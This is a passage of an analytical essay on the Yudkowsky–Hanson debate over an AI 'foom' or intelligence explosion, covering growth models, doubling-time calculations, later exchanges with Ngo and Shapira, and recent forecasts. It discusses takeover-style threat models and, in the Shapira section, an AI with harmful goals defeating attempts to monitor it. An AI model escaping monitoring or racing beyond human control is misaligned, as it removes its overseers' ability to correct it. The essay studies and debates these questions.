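Here *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. As *t* approaches *C*, *y* goes to infinity, so the researchers do an unlimited amount of work before a fixed date.

If the researchers switch to faster chips only after each doubling in speed, the first doubling takes eighteen months. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. The total never passes 36 months, however many doublings follow. If they switch continuously, as in the equation, they benefit from each improvement immediately, and the limit is about 26 months.

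| Doublings completed | Human researchers | Researchers on their own chips, in steps | Researchers on their own chips, continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 36 months | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 3 | 54 months | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 4 | 72 months | 33.8 months | 24.3 months |
| 10 | 180 months | just under 36 months | just under 26 months |

Yudkowsky didn't believe in the infinity, because physics limits how much computation anyone can do in a finite time, so the doublings must slow down at some point. He also considered what would happen if the researchers went ten years, as they experienced time, without improving chips at all. If they ran a thousand times as fast as humans, those ten frustrating years would last less than four days on the calendar.

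He said the scenario was "not supposed to be a realistic vision of the future". He had assumed that robots would keep pace with the chips, and he had not explained how a whole civilization came to run on computers. He had also left out the effects of copying researchers as computing got cheaper, and of people trying to make the ems smarter. The last omission bothered him most, because he thought smarter minds, rather than faster ones, were the interesting part of an intelligence explosion.

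### How strong is the feedback?

Yudkowsky meant the model to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. He compared the difference to investing. If you buy one bond and spend the interest, you have a little more money each year, but if you keep reinvesting the interest, your money grows exponentially. He suggested testing which kind of feedback is present by adding some extra output and seeing how much the growth rate changes. If you gave the ems chips from six doublings ahead, their progress per calendar year would rise 64-fold. If you gave Intel's human engineers computers from ten years ahead, he guessed that chips would double every seventeen months instead of every eighteen.

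A former Intel engineer told Yudkowsky in the comments that this guess was wrong. Designers find the slowest signal paths on a chip by running realistic physical simulations, and the quality of those simulations usually depends on how much computing power they have. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He was less sure about manufacturing, which limits how many transistors fit on a chip and requires a lot of physical experimentation. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea that chip designers relied so heavily on physical simulations.

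The engineer's reply makes it harder to read Moore's Law as a law about thinking time. It agrees with a point a reader had made to Yudkowsky in November, that the design problems get harder as the tools get better. In that case *s = e^y* describes what human thinking achieves with ever better tools on ever harder problems, not what it achieves by itself. Nobody knows how the balance between better tools and harder problems would change if the thinking sped up too.

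The past also fits an account in which each doubling takes, say, six months of thinking and twelve months of building equipment and waiting for experiments. If only the thinking speeds up, the doubling time falls from 18 months to 15, then 13.5, and so on towards a limit of 12. Progress ends up one and a half times as fast, and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky ruled this out by assuming fast robots, and he said that if physical work was the bottleneck, the equation should use the progress of sensors and manipulators instead. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes sceptics who still expect physical hardware work to hold back AI that improves itself.

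Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and complained that it left out things even the simplest growth models usually include. He also said that growth factors can encourage one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky answered that by adding a recursion he meant replacing *y = F(t)* with *dy/dt = F(y)*, not adding just any loop. He agreed that this replacement doesn't always lead to an explosion. Hanson replied that it was then an open question which AIs would fit the new equation.

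Yudkowsky preferred the thinking version of Moore's Law to the calendar version because of what people know about causes, and never claimed that the data favoured it. He was surely right about the causes, since chips don't improve just because time passes. But the version with twelve months of physical work is also about causes, so this argument doesn't rule it out. To choose between that version and the thinking version, you would need to know how much of the time between doublings goes on thinking and how much on things that faster minds couldn't speed up. People could have studied that at Intel in 2008, without waiting for ems.

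## Whose models were tested, and how the claims have fared

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's models were untested, and in the comments on "Underconstrained Abstractions" the two argued about whether Hanson's own models had been tested. Hanson repeated that he relied where he could on concepts that researchers had spent decades vetting. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that by 1970 computers could run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. He then asked whether Moore's Law would have gone the way it did in our world, and which vetted concepts Hanson would use to answer.

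Hanson pointed to his own paper from ten years earlier. He called it crude, but said he had used one of the simplest endogenous growth models. Yudkowsky read it and found nothing about minds that think faster than people. He thought Hanson had only made labour cheaper, at a rate set outside the model. He asked how many assumptions someone may add to an old equation before the result counts as unvetted. Hanson gave no rule, but answered that his approach, "learning by doing", was the simplest standard model of its kind, and that economists' simplest models use a single quantity for all labour.

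### What Hanson's paper contains

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998), started from a textbook equation for output:

*Y = A L^α K^β M^γ*

*L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital and *A* is the general level of technology. The exponents set how much each input affects output. Hanson's one big change was to let *L* include machines that can replace human workers, so labour can grow as fast as people can build the machines. He assumed that technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years, whatever else happens in the economy. On his figures, output doubles every 16 years while humans do the work, and every 18 months once machines can do it.

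So Yudkowsky described the main model correctly. But Hanson also tried a variation in which technology improves as producers gain experience, and computers get cheaper as people build more of them. He set the strength of this learning so that the economy again doubled every 16 years. Then he let machines take over a small part of labour's role.

| Exponent on human labour | Doubling time, technology improves at a fixed rate | Doubling time, technology improves with practice |
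|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no replacement) | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | just under 14 years | none, growth keeps accelerating |
| 0 (full replacement) | 18 months | none, growth keeps accelerating |

Both versions of Hanson's model match the same past, but when machines take over less than 4% of labour's role, one predicts a doubling time of 14 years and the other 13 months. This is a clear example of what Yudkowsky meant by an underconstrained abstraction, and he could have found it in Hanson's own paper. The gap is so wide partly because Hanson had to assume very strong learning in computing to match how fast prices had fallen.

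Hanson put the second version aside "to remain conservative" and used the fixed rate for the rest of the paper. His 2008 description was therefore accurate only for a short passage whose results he had not relied on. That passage also supports Yudkowsky's case, since a standard growth model with one new assumption produced runaway growth. But the model describes growth of the whole economy, so it gives no reason to expect one AI to leave everyone else behind.

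Neither version treats speed of thought separately. Hanson said his single quantity of labour already covered the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky objected that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and that software managers know adding a hundred programmers is no substitute for having a hundred times as much time. He argued that anyone with chips a hundred times faster could run the same researchers a hundred times faster, run a hundred times as many, or mix the two. They would choose whatever worked best, so they must gain at least as much as they would from running the same researchers a hundred times faster.

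Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably let research depend on speed separately from the number of workers. Yudkowsky's argument shows that treating fast minds as extra workers could underestimate them. But speeding up time would also speed up experiments and factories, whereas faster chips might not speed those up.

### Looking for a referee

Yudkowsky returned to the matter on 8 December in "True Sources of Disagreement". He granted that untested abstractions often fail, but he objected to using this to justify models full of "little black boxes" that behave like humans and merely cost less. He asked what happens when someone opens the box and makes the brain bigger or faster, or redesigns it. He also asked readers to compare Hanson's paper with his own model of researchers running on their own chips, and to judge only how far past experience constrained the mathematics. He thought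 Hanson's paper would at best tie with his model on that measure.

Hanson replied that specialists in growth models could judge this, but most readers could not. Yudkowsky doubted that the specialists' experience would carry over, because all of it concerned humans. He was still willing to ask one, and suggested the economist James Miller. Hanson preferred his colleague Garrett Jones, who worked on intelligence and growth. Jones had already seen and liked Hanson's paper, so he was not an ideal judge. Hanson promised to email Jones's reply to Yudkowsky, but the 2013 book does not include one.

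Hanson's model used a production equation that economists had relied on for decades, and Yudkowsky's used Moore's Law, which engineers had followed for decades, but nobody had tested either with machines in place of people. Calling Yudkowsky's model unvetted was therefore a poor reason to prefer Hanson's. Hanson made a better, more specific complaint that a model of research with thinking speed as its only input leaves out money, equipment and the number of researchers, and someone can check how much those matter.

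### Yudkowsky's own checks

If there were no vetted concepts for the part that mattered most, Yudkowsky needed another way to check his reasoning. He described his methods on 9 December in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." One was to prefer conclusions that he could reach by several routes. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had noticed that lawyers avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money or out of jealousy or for revenge. Such a claim sounds weak, but it is more likely to be true than a claim that names only one of those motives.

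He also checked whether he could shrink an argument back to a T-shirt slogan after working through the details. If he could, it probably didn't need every detail to be right. He gave three slogans for a hard takeoff:

- Computing power doubles every eighteen months, so what happens when computers do the research?
- Humans are very like chimps in brain design but far more powerful, so the slope must be steep.
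- Human brains are only four times as large as chimps', and an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much hardware.

He thought any one of these could be enough. If each had a 20% chance of producing a takeoff, and they were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 49%. But all three share a weak point, the assumption that better thinking quickly turns into power. If there is a 60% chance that slow physical experiments block every route, the overall chance falls to about 20%. A slogan doesn't reveal a shared assumption like this, and false arguments can also be short enough to make slogans.

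### The human timescale

Yudkowsky's third method was the antiprediction, a forecast that sounds startling but only denies that something narrow and familiar will happen. He gave the example of a man who told an interviewer that he would play a new lottery and had a fifty-fifty chance, since "either I win or I don't". Telling the man that he won't win sounds like a bold prediction only because he focuses so much on one combination out of millions. Yudkowsky likewise predicted that aliens would have no sense of humour.

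Yudkowsky applied this to the speed of a takeoff. A 2 GHz processor performs two billion steps a second, one after another, so 10^15 steps take about six days and 10^19 take about 158 years. He thought the range between these numbers was fairly narrow, so an AI that went foom would probably take less than a week or more than a century. In the second case, a faster AI would overtake it. He admitted that this was "a pretty naive version" of the argument.

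The gap looks narrow only if you spread your belief evenly over powers of ten, giving the step from one second to ten the same weight as the step from ten years to a hundred. How narrow it looks also depends on the shortest and longest times you include.

| How you spread your belief | Under 6 days | 6 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over powers of ten, from the shortest time in physics (the Planck time) to the age of the universe | 80% | 7% | 13% |
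| Evenly over powers of ten, from 5 seconds to 158,000 years | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Evenly over calendar time, up to 1,000 years | 0.002% | 16% | 84% |

None of these is the correct choice. People can calculate lottery odds because they know how the machine draws the balls and can count the combinations, but nobody knows the process that sets the length of a takeoff. There is some reason to favour the human range while people still build the chips and run the experiments, because their work takes days to decades.

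Hanson had attacked an earlier version of this argument on 4 December, in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". A hockey-stick plan is a business forecast in which sales stay flat and then rise sharply. He imagined a company that analyses many models of demand for its product, and in almost all of them demand grows either much slower or much faster than the interest rate. The company admits that the fast models have perhaps a 0.1% chance of being right, but if they are, a million-dollar investment would return billions, so it calls the venture a bargain.

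Hanson wrote that the plan is flawed because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. The share of imaginable models that show explosive growth is not the same as the share of real ventures that achieve it. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google show that no law forbids such growth, but he agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off. Hanson said he had never claimed that explosive growth doesn't happen.

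Hanson then asked him to define "recursion" precisely. Yudkowsky again described a new feedback loop, from what a process produces back to the design of the process. Hanson replied that better transport lets people trade over larger areas, which allows more specialised firms, including firms that improve transport. That is also a new feedback loop, but it didn't make growth explode. Yudkowsky's definition leaves out the strength of the loop, which is what matters.

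### What the two men got right

One forecast in Hanson's paper has reached its date. He cited his projection from past growth that the economy would shift to doubling every one or two years around 2025, a median estimate with large uncertainty. In 2026 the world economy still grows by a few per cent a year. This counts a little against his method, though a median estimate should be too early about half the time.

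*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's position that "at some point" an AI will race ahead of everything else over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The prediction gives no date, so the fact that no AI had done this by late 2026 doesn't refute it.

One piece of Yudkowsky's nearby evidence is out of date. In 2008 he could fairly say that AI programs rarely shared what they had learned. Developers now routinely download a published model's weights, the numbers set during its training, and train it further for their own purposes. They also train small models on the answers of large ones. Hanson expected such copying to keep any leader's advantage small. Copying is limited, though, because companies keep the weights of many of their strongest models private. The change since 2008 shows that a claim can pass a nearby test and later stop being true.

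In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on a related point about expected utility theory, which describes agents as weighing how much they want an outcome against how likely it is. Yudkowsky treated the theory as a deep truth about minds, including future AIs. Ngo said that a theory so deep should have led to successful predictions in unexpected places, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know.

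Yudkowsky answered that most of its predictions seem too obvious to impress anyone. For example, evolutionary theory predicts that people will enjoy sex, but nobody counts this as a success because they already knew it. He said he would have loved to have detailed advance predictions, but he had to reason from natural selection and human beings because he had nothing else to learn from. In a later session, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached human generality. Yudkowsky replied, "not especially that come to mind".

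Yudkowsky was right that known facts can support a theory, but several theories can fit the same facts. He gave that warning in 2008, and it applies to his theory too. Ngo, for example, said he had once found it fairly convincing that AIs would take off because humans had. When he looked into the details, he decided that a sudden change in culture had caused part of the human rise, and that training an AI would involve nothing similar. Yudkowsky replied that AIs would have other advantages, such as the ability to run more and more of the same mind.

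By then Yudkowsky had also looked back on the debate with Hanson, and thought events had gone further in his direction than he himself had argued. He was surprised that such a simple design could produce systems with general abilities, and that these systems improved so quickly when people gave them more computing power. But they had done this without self-improvement, which he had once thought necessary. He now found it more plausible that the world would spend some time with very capable AI before any foom.

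Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument about self-improvement had been sound but had concerned the wrong subject, because ordinary scaling came first. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make self-improvement less important, and Yudkowsky accepted this. The objection resembles Hanson's old worry about relying on one striking abstraction, although scaling coming first went against Hanson's expectations too.

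Hanson's view had changed little by 2022, when he published *Foom Update*. He acknowledged that simple designs trained on huge datasets had done impressively well on a wide range of tasks, but noted that they were still far from displacing people in much of their work. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts, in an interview published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more later.

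Hanson still held much the same view when he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2024. According to Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson thought human-level AI might be a century away, because he judged progress by how many jobs machines had taken over. He expected the economy eventually to double every two months instead of every 15 years, and thought job losses would give people enough warning. Shapira compared relying on that warning to tigers waiting for data on the Industrial Revolution before evolving a defence.

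Hanson estimated the chance of disaster at less than 1% by multiplying the chances of seven conditions. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, the total is 0.8%. Shapira objected that they are not independent, since someone who accepts that an AI improves enormously and has harmful goals should also expect attempts to monitor it to fail. If the first condition has a 50% chance and each of the other six then has an 80% chance, the total is 13%. Dependence also affects Yudkowsky's argument, which has several routes to a takeoff. His total is too high if the routes fail together.

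### AI that does AI research

Economists have since applied ordinary growth theory to the question Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) explained the acceleration of economic growth over the last 10,000 years by a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because people can use extra output to build more of them. A speaker on Epoch After Hours said that in the standard model only a shortage of researchers holds technology back, so automating research would make growth very fast, but doubted that the model was complete. Someone who follows Hanson's advice to use vetted models can therefore expect explosive growth, though spread through the economy.

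Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done improves AI researchers by *r* doublings, and that they then do all further research. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so progress slows. If *r* is 1.2, each takes about 13% less time, and if the first takes a year, all the rest would in theory finish within another seven. The thinking version of Moore's Law leads to an explosion because it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It is hard to measure *r* from past data because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power increased together.

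Expert opinion has changed faster than the measured evidence. In early 2026, after a year of scepticism, many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. One question that year was whether Anthropic's Mythos model had made the company's staff four times as productive. Even if it had, progress would not necessarily have been four times as fast, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time people spend building equipment and waiting for experiments.

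The podcast's follow-up, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means it more than triples each year. With so much new hardware, AI would probably have improved quickly even if AI models had contributed nothing to the research, so we can't tell from rapid progress alone which version of Moore's Law is right.
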